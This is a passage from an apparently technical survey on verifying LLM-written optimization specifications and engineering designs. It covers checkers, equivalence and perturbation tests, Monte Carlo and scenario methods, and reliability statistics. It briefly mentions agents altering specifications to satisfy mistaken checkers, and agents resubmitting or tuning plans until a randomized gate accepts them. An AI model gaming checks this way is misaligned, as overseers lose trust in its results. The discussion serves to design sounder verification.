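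Yang and Wang also ran 15 selected briefs from start to finish. The agent correctly refused one and released 14 designs, all with specifications that matched the reference. The median session took about three minutes.

Even these designs did not quite solve the problem as specified. The system chose a simulation grid with blocks two to eight times smaller than the specification stated. The filter that smooths the design is sized in blocks, so its physical length shrank by the same factor. The shorter filter permits finer details than the engineer's settings would have produced. Yang and Wang recommend that the engineer approve the actual grid and filter before release. The software can therefore change the problem before it reaches the solver, even when the agent has read the request correctly.

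### Writing a checker from the request

Researchers can compare each specification with a correct one in an experiment, but in ordinary use nobody has a correct one. A second program can instead check the solution against the request without using the specification. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) tested this on 100 constraint-programming problems. Three agents wrote specifications, and three others wrote checkers for the finished solutions. If most of the checkers rejected a solution, the agent behind it read their feedback and code, then either repaired its specification or dismissed the feedback. A final group of agents compared all the evidence and voted on which specification to use.

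For the workshop, such a checker would calculate that 40 tables out of 140 pieces is less than a third and reject the plan. It would do this regardless of how the agent had written its specification, as long as the checker itself had interpreted the request correctly.

Checkers are often wrong too. Qwen3-Next solved 78.0 percent of the problems by majority vote among the solutions from three specifications. Adding checkers and repairing specifications in response to them gave 77.7 percent. Song and Cohen found that agents had altered specifications to satisfy mistaken checkers. The complete system, in which agents also weighed the checkers' verdicts before voting, solved 82.3 percent. The voting agents without checkers solved 78.7 percent, so checkers and voting agents seem to help mainly in combination.

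A checker of this kind also tests only one solution, so it can't detect a specification that is too strict. Suppose the agent writes "at least half" instead of "at least a third". The solver returns 40 chairs and 40 tables, for a profit of 5,000. That plan meets all the owner's conditions, so even a perfect checker passes it, and the owner doesn't know that the workshop could have made 1,800 more.

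### Comparing two specifications

An equivalence test checks whether two specifications allow exactly the same plans. A solver searches for a plan that one permits and the other forbids, and if none exists, the specifications are equivalent. For the correct and reversed workshop rules, the solver could return 100 chairs and 40 tables, which only the reversed rule permits, and 10 chairs and 10 tables, which only the correct rule permits.

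These examples make good questions for the owner, who doesn't need to read a formula to say whether 100 chairs and 40 tables is acceptable. The system needs to ask only when two drafts conflict, which should avoid many of the needless questions in the AgenticTO experiment.

Comparing only the best profits is a much weaker check. A specification with the reversed rule and one with no table rule both give a best profit of 7,700. Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a language model reached the correct optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

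The result of an equivalence test also depends on what it compares. *ORSMT* (2026) uses logic solvers to compare a model's written formulas with the code it produced from them, across 3,034 problems and six language models. This can expose a symbol that changed between the formula and the code. But both come from a single reading of the request, so if the agent wrongly wrote "at most" in the formula and repeated it in the code, the two still match. In 6,590 cases, ORSMT rebuilt the code from the formulas, and the two then agreed every time, but in 1,396 of those cases no plan could meet the constraints.

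### Translating the specification back

The owner could also read the specification in ordinary language, where a mistake like "At most a third of the pieces may be tables" is easy to notice. An automatic comparison with the request might catch it too. Peran and colleagues describe one such method, SAC-Opt, which reconstructs the meaning of a formulation to find and repair logical errors. They report a gain of 21.9 percent on complex linear problems.

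Chip designers can fully automate the comparison because they start from a precisely defined circuit. In *SpecLoop* (2026), a language model writes a specification for an existing circuit. A model then rebuilds the circuit from that specification, and an equivalence checker compares the result with the original. In one example, the specification gave a counter the wrong type of reset. The rebuilt counter had the same fault, so the checker reported a mismatch and the model corrected the specification.

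A business request has no exact version to compare the translation with, so somebody has to judge whether the two match. The model that translates the formula into words should not see the request, since it might repeat the owner's words instead of describing the formula. A translation can also be ambiguous in the same way as the request. If the owner meant pieces sold and the specification counts pieces made, a translation that says only "pieces" will look right to the owner. A concrete plan with separate figures for production and sales would be more likely to reveal the difference.

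### Changing a number and solving again

A perturbation test changes one number in the specification and checks whether the solution changes as expected. Suppose the minimum share of tables rises from a third to a half. In the correct specification, the workshop can then make no more chairs than tables, so the best plan is 40 of each and profit falls from 6,800 to 5,000. In the reversed specification, the limit becomes "at most half", which the plan of 100 chairs and 40 tables still meets, so profit stays at 7,700.

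A much stricter rule that costs nothing is suspicious, but it does not prove an error. Tightening a correct rule also costs nothing if the plan already meets the stricter version. If the owner had asked for a share of at least a tenth, for example, raising it to a fifth would not change the plan of 100 chairs and 40 tables.

Lowering the share to a fifth gives firmer evidence. The correct specification then allows 100 chairs and 40 tables, and profit rises to 7,700. The reversed specification caps the share at a fifth, so the best plan is 100 chairs and 25 tables, and profit falls to 6,500. Relaxing a minimum can't reduce the best profit, because every previously allowed plan is still allowed. If the share is supposed to be a minimum, the fall in profit proves that the specification is wrong.

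*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates a simpler version. A language model lists the constraints and the cost or revenue terms that the request should produce. For each item, the system drastically changes the number behind it, for example by multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves again. If the objective moves by less than 5 percent, the system treats the item as missing and asks the language model for a repair. A change between 5 and 30 percent counts as uncertain, and a larger change or an infeasible result counts as a pass.

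This procedure checks for missing parts and can easily pass a reversed one. A share would probably fall under "other" numbers, which ReLoop multiplies by 0.01. In the reversed specification, this change virtually bans tables and cuts profit by 42 percent, from 7,700 to 4,500, so the rule passes. In the correct specification, the same change almost removes the rule and raises profit by 13 percent, which ReLoop classifies as uncertain.

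Even if another test exposed the reversal, ReLoop might not keep the correction. To prevent harmful repairs, it undoes any repair that changes the objective by more than 4 percent, and correcting the reversed rule lowers profit by almost 12 percent.

### False alarms and blind spots

ReLoop's thresholds can also cause it to reject a correct specification. If the system treats the sales limit of 100 chairs as a demand and multiplies it by 100, the correct plan doesn't change, because the table rule already restricts the workshop to 80 chairs. ReLoop would then wrongly report the sales limit as missing.

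In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) reimplemented the threshold test and found that it wrongly flagged 54.9 percent of 326 correct specifications. Their own tests flagged none, because they report an error only when the result changes in a way that is mathematically impossible for a correct specification. For example, adding capacity must never make the best result worse. *OptiLoop* includes a similar check on whether planned quantities move in the right direction when a price applies.

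The stricter standard lets many errors through. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1 percent of the main types of error they planted. They caught 40.4 percent of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged, which comparing answers could never find. A full set of tests took 0.014 seconds per specification.

Li and Hai also proved that such tests cannot detect certain errors. One is an unnecessary constraint that doesn't affect the solution at any of the values tried. Another is a unit error in a single number. If the agent enters 0.5 machine hours per table instead of 5, raising the hours per table still reduces profit or leaves it unchanged, as it should. Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products can reveal such an error, since the total should stay the same, but that test doesn't apply here because the workshop's table rule means that chairs and tables are not interchangeable.

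The reversed table rule would probably pass as well. Li and Hai's test for shares only raises them, which leaves the reversed plan at 7,700. Their system for free-text requests doesn't test shares at all. Adding a test that lowers the share would catch the reversed rule.

The guarantee against false alarms also depends on each number being labelled correctly, for instance as a capacity or a minimum requirement. When a language model did the labelling, the tests flagged 155 specifications whose optimal value was right. About a quarter of those had a real defect, and most of the other alarms came from wrong labels.

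### Results on interacting constraints

Lian and colleagues also built RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 inventory problems in which the constraints affect one another. A typical problem covers three to five products over four to eight periods. Deliveries take time, but ordering early to allow for this may fill the limited storage with goods that expire before anyone buys them. Models often number the remaining shelf life backwards, so that fresh stock expires immediately, a mistake much like the workshop's reversal.

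DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that produced a feasible solution for 91.1 percent of the problems, but they found the correct optimal value for only 0.5 percent, or one problem in 190. Claude Opus 4.6 found the correct value for 22.6 percent on its own and 31.1 percent with ReLoop. With ReLoop, all of its programs produced a feasible solution, so more than two thirds of them solved the wrong problem without any sign of failure. Newer models may do better.

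That increase came entirely from a prompt that made the model write out the mathematics before the code, and the perturbation tests contributed nothing. The tests did help on 203 shorter problems with more separate constraints, where they raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 percent by correcting 11 answers and making 2 correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues explain that changing a number clearly reveals a missing constraint, whereas a specification that misunderstands the whole problem can still respond plausibly to the change.

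The comparison in *ORSMT* supports the same conclusion. Its solvers found 1,114 programs that wrongly allowed some plans. ReLoop returned a verdict on 1,109 of these programs and passed 1,090.

### When the checker shares the mistake

CP-SynC and ReLoop each use one language model both to write the specification and to work out what a correct one should contain. CP-SynC's checkers don't see the specification, which prevents them from copying its errors, but the model can still misread the same sentence twice. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this risk for ReLoop, where a model that overlooks a constraint when writing the program may also leave it off the list of constraints to test.

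Suppose a model misreads one rule in ten. If a second reading were independent of the first, both would be wrong on one rule in a hundred, and their errors would often differ. But if a confusing sentence causes the misreading, the second reading may repeat the first one's error almost every time. A different model can help, but only where its mistakes differ from the first model's.

The owner's past decisions are a more independent source. If the owner once turned down a plan for 100 chairs and 40 tables because it had too few tables, that case exposes the reversed rule, as does an approved plan for 10 of each. Old plans are less likely to reveal a slightly wrong limit, because few of them fall close to it.

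## What can random inputs and repeated runs show?

The checks so far test one result against one set of numbers. Yang and Wang tested AgenticTO with a single load case per part, so a certificate for a bracket doesn't cover a load that is a tenth larger or comes from another angle. The workshop's plan likewise assumes exactly 400 machine hours. Repeating a check with many different inputs shows whether the result still holds.

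Repeated runs can also test the system that produced the design. A language model may write a correct specification from a request once and a faulty one from the same request the next time, so one good run is weak evidence about the next. The system's reliability and the design's robustness need separate tests, because an unreliable agent sometimes produces a robust plan and a very consistent agent may return the same fragile plan every time.

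### A chance constraint for the workshop

Suppose breakdowns and sick leave make the workshop's monthly machine hours vary. The hours follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 30, so about two thirds of months have between 370 and 430 hours. The plan of 80 chairs and 40 tables needs 360 hours, which is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean. The workshop would have at least that many hours with a probability of about 0.91, so it would fall short in about one month in eleven.

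The owner might instead require a plan that is feasible in at least 95 percent of months. A constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability is a chance constraint. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, trace the idea to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. With H for the hours available, the workshop's version is:

P(2c + 5t ≤ H) ≥ 0.95

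If the available hours are normally distributed, an ordinary constraint can replace this one. In 95 percent of months, the workshop has at least 400 − 1.645 × 30 = 350.65 hours, so the plan may use no more than that. The solver now returns a plan for 77 chairs and 39 tables, which takes 349 hours and earns 6,585. The probability of having enough hours is about 0.955. One more chair would raise the profit to 6,630, but it would also raise the hours to 351 and lower the probability to 0.949, just under the required 0.95. The extra reliability reduces the workshop's profit by 215 from the original 6,800.

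The owner also has to decide whether the 95 percent applies to each condition separately or to both at once. If machine hours and timber deliveries are each sufficient in 95 percent of months, and they vary independently, both are sufficient in only about 90 percent of months.

### How many draws a Monte Carlo test needs

A formula gives the workshop's probability because only one quantity varies. If the hours per table, the orders and the deliveries all vary together, there is usually no such formula. In a Monte Carlo test, a program instead draws random values for the uncertain inputs, checks the plan against them, repeats this many times and reports the share of draws in which the plan was feasible.

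That share is an estimate with a sampling error. These are typical results for the two plans:

| Plan | True probability | Feasible in 1,000 draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 chairs, 40 tables | 0.909 | 909 | 89.0 to 92.5% |
| 77 chairs, 39 tables | 0.955 | 955 | 94.0 to 96.6% |

The interval for the original plan lies entirely below 95 percent, so the test rejects the plan. A few hundred draws would often be enough to reject it, but with 1,000 draws the test fails to do so only about one time in a thousand.

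The same 1,000 draws can't confirm that the new plan meets the requirement, because its interval includes values on both sides of 95 percent. The new plan exceeds the requirement by only about half a percentage point, whereas the original misses it by four, so the interval has to be much narrower. A typical test needs about 6,000 draws to put the whole interval above 95 percent, and a nine-in-ten chance of that result requires about 16,000. Checking the workshop's arithmetic 16,000 times takes a moment, but running a one-minute physics simulation that many times would take eleven days.

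A plan with more slack takes fewer simulations to confirm. An engineer who can't run thousands of them may therefore prefer a slightly heavier part that meets the requirement by a wide margin.

### The distribution is an assumption

A million draws would give a very precise probability, but only for the assumed distribution. The new plan misses the requirement if the true standard deviation is above about 31 hours. At 32 hours, for example, it is feasible with probability 0.944.

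The workshop would have trouble estimating the figure that closely. Suppose it has two years of monthly records with a standard deviation of 30. Even if the hours are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 23 to 42. The hours may also not follow a bell curve. If a major breakdown stops production in one month in twenty and the other months follow the assumed curve, the new plan's probability falls to about 0.91. Drawing more samples from the curve would not reveal this, because the curve does not include such breakdowns.

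The certificate should therefore include any Monte Carlo result together with the distribution behind it and the source of that distribution's figures. Recomputing the result with a few plausible alternatives, such as standard deviations of 25, 35 and 40, takes little work and shows how much the result depends on the assumed distribution.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach does not require choosing a distribution. It finds the best plan that is feasible in every case in a sample. These cases, called scenarios, may come from a simulation or from past records.

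A plan that works in every sampled case can still fail in a new one. Its violation probability V is the chance that it does. Campi and Garatti proved a limit on the risk that V exceeds a chosen level ε:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here N is the number of scenarios, d is the number of decision variables, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The user picks ε and an acceptable risk, usually written β, and increases N until the right-hand side is no larger than β.

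With two variables and ε = 0.05, 93 scenarios reduce the risk to 5 percent, and 279 reduce it to one in 100,000. Raising confidence therefore takes relatively few extra scenarios, while reducing ε takes many more. For ten variables and a risk of one in 100,000, Campi and Garatti give 581 scenarios for ε = 0.05 and 2,942 for ε = 0.01. An earlier bound required 1,344 and 8,675.

One example of the result uses 1,650 random points on a plane. A program finds the narrowest strip that contains them all by choosing three variables: the strip's slope, height and width. Whatever distribution produced the points, the risk that the strip contains less than 99 percent of it is about one in 100,000.

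The theorem covers convex problems, in which any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. The workshop's problem is not convex, because a plan cannot include 77.5 chairs, but a direct argument works. Only the sampled month with the fewest hours limits the plan, so the plan can fail in more than 5 percent of future months only if none of the sampled months was among the worst 5 percent. For 59 independent months, the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent.

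The workshop has at most one scenario whose removal would change the solution, which the theory calls a support scenario. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, likewise uses an upper limit on the number of support scenarios to choose the sample size.

The method's weakness is that its plans can be too cautious. If the worst of the 59 months had 331 hours, the best plan would be 73 chairs and 37 tables, for a profit of 6,245. That is 340 less than the workshop could earn if it knew the distribution. Each extra scenario can make the plan more conservative, whereas extra draws in a Monte Carlo test only make the estimate more precise. Fifty-nine months is also nearly five years of records, and the guarantee assumes that future months will resemble them. A new machine would make the old months a poor guide.

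The plan can be tested on a fresh sample of scenarios, but not on the original ones, because the solver chose it to succeed in those. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) uses both the original scenarios and new ones to bound the violation probability.

### Testing the software with random inputs

Random inputs can also expose errors in the gate, the solver code or any other program in the system. This is called property-based testing. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes its three parts: a property that must hold for every permitted input, a generator that draws inputs, and an oracle that checks the property on each one.

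*PBT-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program with a bug. The program picks one element, the pivot, and divides the others into smaller and larger ones, but it loses any that equal the pivot. It works on every list without duplicates. The test checks that the output is in order and contains exactly the elements of the input. Random generation soon produces a list with duplicates that fails this test, and the testing tool then shrinks the list to a minimal failing case that a programmer can understand quickly.

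The workshop's gate could contain a similar bug. Suppose a programmer writes the table rule with division that drops the remainder, so that a third of 121 pieces becomes 40. The gate then passes 81 chairs and 40 tables, although 40 is less than a third of 121. It still handles all the familiar plans correctly, rejecting 100 chairs with 40 tables and passing both 80 chairs with 40 tables and 10 chairs with 10 tables.

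The property to test is that the gate never passes a plan with more than two chairs per table. Within the sales limits there are 4,141 combinations of chairs and tables, and the faulty gate wrongly passes 82 of them, about one in fifty. A hundred random plans have an 86 percent chance of including at least one of those 82, and 500 almost certainly would. Shrinking reduces a failing plan to one chair and no tables. For a problem this small, a program could also try every combination.

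Writing a good property is harder than writing a single example, as *PBT-Bench* points out, because the programmer has to state what must be true of every output and choose inputs that are likely to violate it. Language models can help, but a model that derives the property from the program may restate what the program already does, including any bugs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) therefore derives properties from the requirements document, and an agent reads the program only to find inputs likely to violate them. In the workshop, the property would come from the owner's sentence about a third of the pieces rather than from the gate's code.

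Similar tests work on the whole agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) changes the wording of requests and introduces faults in the tools, then checks whether the agent still reaches the required state.

### What a count of successes shows

An agent's success rate is a share estimated from a sample, just like a plan's feasibility. The simplest interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If an agent never fails in 20 runs, it gives an interval of exactly 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the observed share, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

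[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Vyas and Stoev report a range of 76 to 94 percent for PHACT's 44 valid designs. This range is a Wilson interval; the simple formula gives 79 to 97 percent.

If no trial fails, the useful figure is the highest failure rate that is still plausible. At a true failure rate r, the chance of 80 independent successes is (1 − r)⁸⁰, which equals 5 percent when r is about 3.7 percent. A clean record in 80 trials, like PHACT's, therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. (The 4.5 percent given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on this side instead of 5 percent.) Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the limit. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and bringing it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

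### One success in k attempts, or k in k

Researchers report the results of an agent's repeated runs in three ways. The table is for a hypothetical agent that has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at a task, independent of its other attempts.

| Measure | What it gives | With five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | 80% |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 99.97% |
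| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts succeed | 33% |

The right measure depends on how the agent is used. If it drafts specifications and a reliable check selects a good one, a single success may be enough, so pass@k is a fair measure. If it changes bookings or pays refunds, each attempt has consequences, so pass^k is closer to what the firm needs.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and support for bank and consulting staff. The agent talked to a simulated customer and worked on a company's databases. A run succeeded only if the databases ended in the right state, with no missing or extra changes, and some tasks also had conditions on the final reply.

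Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, an open model, was only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4 percent, but completed just 17.6 percent of the tasks in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, completed about 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 11 percent every time, so a demonstration that showed the best of several runs would make it look far more dependable than it is.

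The average also hides large differences between tasks: Opus 5 handles many dependably and fails often on others. It succeeded 20 times in a row on almost half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03 percent of them. A firm can therefore give the agent only the kinds of request that it completes every time.

Retries help less than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model that solves an average problem from a mathematics test 27 percent of the time. With ten attempts at each problem, it solves 61 percent of them, rather than the 96 percent expected if all were equally hard, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

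Engineering tasks show the same gap between occasional and consistent success. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) had models write programs for finite-element analysis, which simulates a part by dividing it into small pieces. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5 percent when at least one of three attempts had to succeed and 77.1 percent when all three did. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them passed every time.

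*WRIT* (2026) estimates pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, this gives 4/10, or 40 percent. Cubing the 80 percent success rate instead gives 51 percent, but with so few runs that method overestimates pass^k on average.

### More tasks or more repeats?

A tester with money for 1,000 runs can try 1,000 tasks once each or 50 tasks 20 times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average success rate for M tasks with N runs each:

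(B + W/N) / M

B measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but running each task more times reduces only the W term.

Suppose the agent has a 90 percent success rate on half of all tasks and 50 percent on the other half, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. With 50 tasks and 20 runs each, the standard error of the average success rate is 3.1 percentage points, and more runs of the same tasks cannot bring it below 2.8. With 1,000 tasks and one run each, it is 1.4 points. Adding new tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average than repeating the same ones, but only repeated runs can show which tasks the agent completes consistently.

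Milletarì and Kundu also warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same overall, at 66.5 and 65.4 percent, but GPT-5.4 led by 68 to 50 percent on travel bookings, while Opus 5 led by 66 to 55 percent on consulting support. A hotel chain that looked only at the overall scores would have little reason to prefer GPT-5.4, despite its lead on bookings.

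An average success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures such as rule compliance and error severity separate instead of merging them into one score, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A tester who sets the minimum afterwards may be tempted to choose one the agent has already met.

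### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Suppose system A completes 44 of 50 requests and system B completes 38 of the same 50. Their Wilson intervals, 76 to 94 percent and 63 to 86 percent, overlap. But because both systems worked on the same requests, we can compare them with a paired test, which uses only the requests that one system completed and the other did not.

Suppose systems A and B are given the same requests, and A succeeds on 44 and B on 38. A might succeed on six requests where B fails, while B never succeeds where A fails. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The totals would be the same if A alone succeeded on 12 requests and B alone on six, but the chance would then be about 24 percent. A comparison should therefore report how many requests only A completed and how many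 only B completed.

Iyengar used paired statistical tests for his main comparisons. They supported most of the advantages he reported, but not the 0.32-percentage-point advantage over always choosing the strongest model on programming problems with real tests.

### Stopping a test early

Agent runs cost money, so a tester would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the results after every run and stopping at the first "significant" one is misleading. An ordinary significance test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the tester applies it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm, and a tester who keeps checking is certain to get one eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

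Sequential tests are designed for checking results repeatedly as runs accumulate. Abraham Wald's 1945 version compares two success rates, for example a required 90 percent and an unacceptable 70 percent. The tester starts with a score of 1. A failure is three times as likely under the lower rate (30 percent versus 10 percent), so each failure multiplies the score by 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the score reaches 20, the tester concludes that the agent misses the requirement.

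Three failures in a row give a score of 27, which ends the test. Three failures and two successes give a score of about 16, so the test continues. For an agent that meets the 90 percent requirement, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the test runs.

The score, which statisticians call an e-process, behaves like the money of a gambler betting that the agent fails the requirement. If the agent meets the requirement, the gambler's odds are fair or unfavourable, and the stake is unlikely ever to grow to 20 times its original size. In the workshop's Monte Carlo test, a sequential test aimed at a feasibility rate of 91 percent would reject the original plan after a little over 200 draws on average.

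Zhou and colleagues extend the method to testers who use earlier results to choose the next case, as people do when they look for an agent's weak spots. Their tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Failing to find a weak spot doesn't prove there are none, because the tester may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports a general claim of robustness only if the search method would eventually find any weak group of cases.

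Choosing inputs adaptively causes problems when the goal is to estimate an average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. The tool requires tasks from a well-defined population in random order. It also assumes that the model behaves consistently, so an update by the provider during the evaluation can undermine the result.

### Repeated attempts find the gaps in a gate

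An agent can submit many designs, so even a small error rate in the gate matters. If the gate wrongly passes 1 percent of bad designs, the chance that at least one of 50 independent bad designs gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. If no design can meet the request, every design that passes is a false acceptance.

For requests that do have a solution, the danger depends on how often the agent gets the design right. Iyengar derives the chance that a system with N attempts releases a correct answer:

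(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Here s is the chance that the gate accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that the attempt is both correct and accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate can never exceed a/s. If the gate accepts every correct design and 1 percent of the bad ones, the results are:

| Attempts that are correct | Released designs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
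| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% |
| None | 100% |

The same gate is thus fairly dependable on easy requests and close to useless on very hard ones. More attempts make the gate more likely to release a design, but they don't make that design more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when wrong programs cause harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number for a weak model can be zero.

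A gate's error rate also depends on which model it checks. Iyengar compared 17 language models whose programs had to pass a fixed set of tests. The share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A stronger model also makes far fewer mistakes, so its accepted programs can still be more reliable. If a weak model is right 5 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, then at these rates about 22 percent of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. A firm that changes its model should still measure the gate's error rate again.

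Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine judgements raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

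A Monte Carlo gate can also accept a bad plan if an agent keeps resubmitting it. Suppose the workshop's gate tests each submission on 100 new random draws and accepts a plan that is feasible in at least 95 of them. The 360-hour plan should fail, but it has about a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If an agent submits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 64 percent. The gate can prevent this by recording the result for each plan and not retesting it, or by using thousands of draws. Using the same draws every time would also make resubmission useless, but an agent that learns from the rejections could adjust its plan to fit those draws.

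### Fresh data after a choice

Choosing the best of several candidates creates a related error, called the winner's curse. Suppose a firm tries 20 versions of a prompt on 50 requests each, and every version has a true success rate of 80 percent. The scores will differ by luck, and the best will typically be around 90 percent, so the firm would expect a ten-point improvement that does not exist.

The remedy is to test the chosen version on requests that weren't used to choose it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a method for firms with few test cases. After the search for prompts ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of test cases in two. One part determines how much weight each candidate receives, and the other measures the result. Averaging over many splits makes the estimate less dependent on any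 one split. In their experiments with eleven open models, the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and correcting for this sometimes changed whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

The same error can occur when a solver's data are predictions. If a model estimates the profit from hundreds of possible offers to customers, the solver favours those with the highest estimates, which are more likely to be overestimates even if the model is accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research papers that optimized decisions in this way. In eleven of them, or 21 percent, the researchers set aside test data to check the prediction model but never used it to evaluate the chosen policy, and reported the model's own estimate of the gain instead.

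For the workshop, fresh data could be 50 of the owner's past requests that nobody used while writing the prompts and the gate. The workshop tests the system on them once. If the workshop then changes a prompt because of a failure in that test, those requests have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

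## What has the approach achieved in engineering design?

Agents working with solvers have sized amplifier circuits, laid out parts of chips and prepared loads for a jet-engine component, and checks outside the model have confirmed much of this work. Most of the designs exist only on a computer, however, so the value of each result depends on the kind of check behind it. A steel bracket illustrates four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

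| Evidence | For the bracket | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file runs | The program produces a shape | The shape may be too weak for any load |
| The simulation meets the constraints | The computed stress and weight are within their limits | The simulation may contain an error or simplify too much |
| An independent tool agrees | A second program computes similar values | Both programs may have received the wrong load |
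| A built object performs | A real bracket carries the load in a test | Another copy may differ, or the bracket may crack after years of use |

An independent tool is most useful if it works differently from the first. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) describes an agent that designs a chip component for splitting light between two channels. One solver calculates the patterns of light that the channels can carry, and these determine the component's dimensions. A second program then simulates the light wave travelling through the component. Because the two programs use different methods, they are unlikely to share a numerical flaw.

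The tests of PHACT, RAC and AgenticTO described earlier all concern designs that met their constraints in software.

### Conceptual design, where little can be checked

At the start of a project, engineers often have a list of aims but few exact limits. *Agentic Large Language Models for Conceptual Systems Engineering and Design* (Massoudi and Fuge, 2025) tested agents at this stage. The agents were asked to design a solar-powered water filter with ten requirements, including flow, power, cost and the removal of microbes. They had to divide the system into parts, choose a physical form for each and write Python programs to simulate them.

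Massoudi and Fuge compared a team of agents in nine roles with a pair in which one agent proposed designs and the other criticized them. They tested both setups with two open 70-billion-parameter models at three levels of randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

Between 1 and 100 percent of the programs ran without error, depending on the combination. The 100 percent result came from designs with only one part each. The test was also very lenient, because it started each program with an option that normally prints a help message, so a program could pass without calculating anything.

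The designs cited at most 20 percent of the requirements, and nine of the 12 combinations cited none. These figures are low partly because the count included labels written as "SR-01" but not "SR01". Massoudi and Fuge inspected the best design by hand and found that its code mentioned six of the ten requirements but left out microbes and cost.

That design also contained physics errors in two programs, although both ran. The solar program omitted the panel's area. The pump program used specific gravity, which is 1 for water, instead of density, which is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre.

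Massoudi and Fuge set out seven levels of validation, from whether the code runs to agreement with laboratory data, but measured only the first. As a next step, they suggest attaching units to every quantity so that a program can detect errors such as the missing panel area. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone would still have to turn an aim such as portability into a weight limit before a gate could test it.

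### AIDL: drawings with a constraint solver

Drawings are easier to check than concepts because geometric relations are exact. *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIDL, a programming language for two-dimensional technical drawings. As with RAC, the model specifies relations and other software computes the coordinates.

To draw a telephone handset, for example, the model creates a rectangle, some lines and some arcs. It specifies that an arc ends at a corner of the rectangle and that two lines have the same length. A solver moves and resizes the shapes until every relation holds. Drawings can contain parts within parts, such as a telephone with a base, a receiver and a dial. The solver works on the smaller parts first and then, where possible, moves the finished parts without reshaping them.

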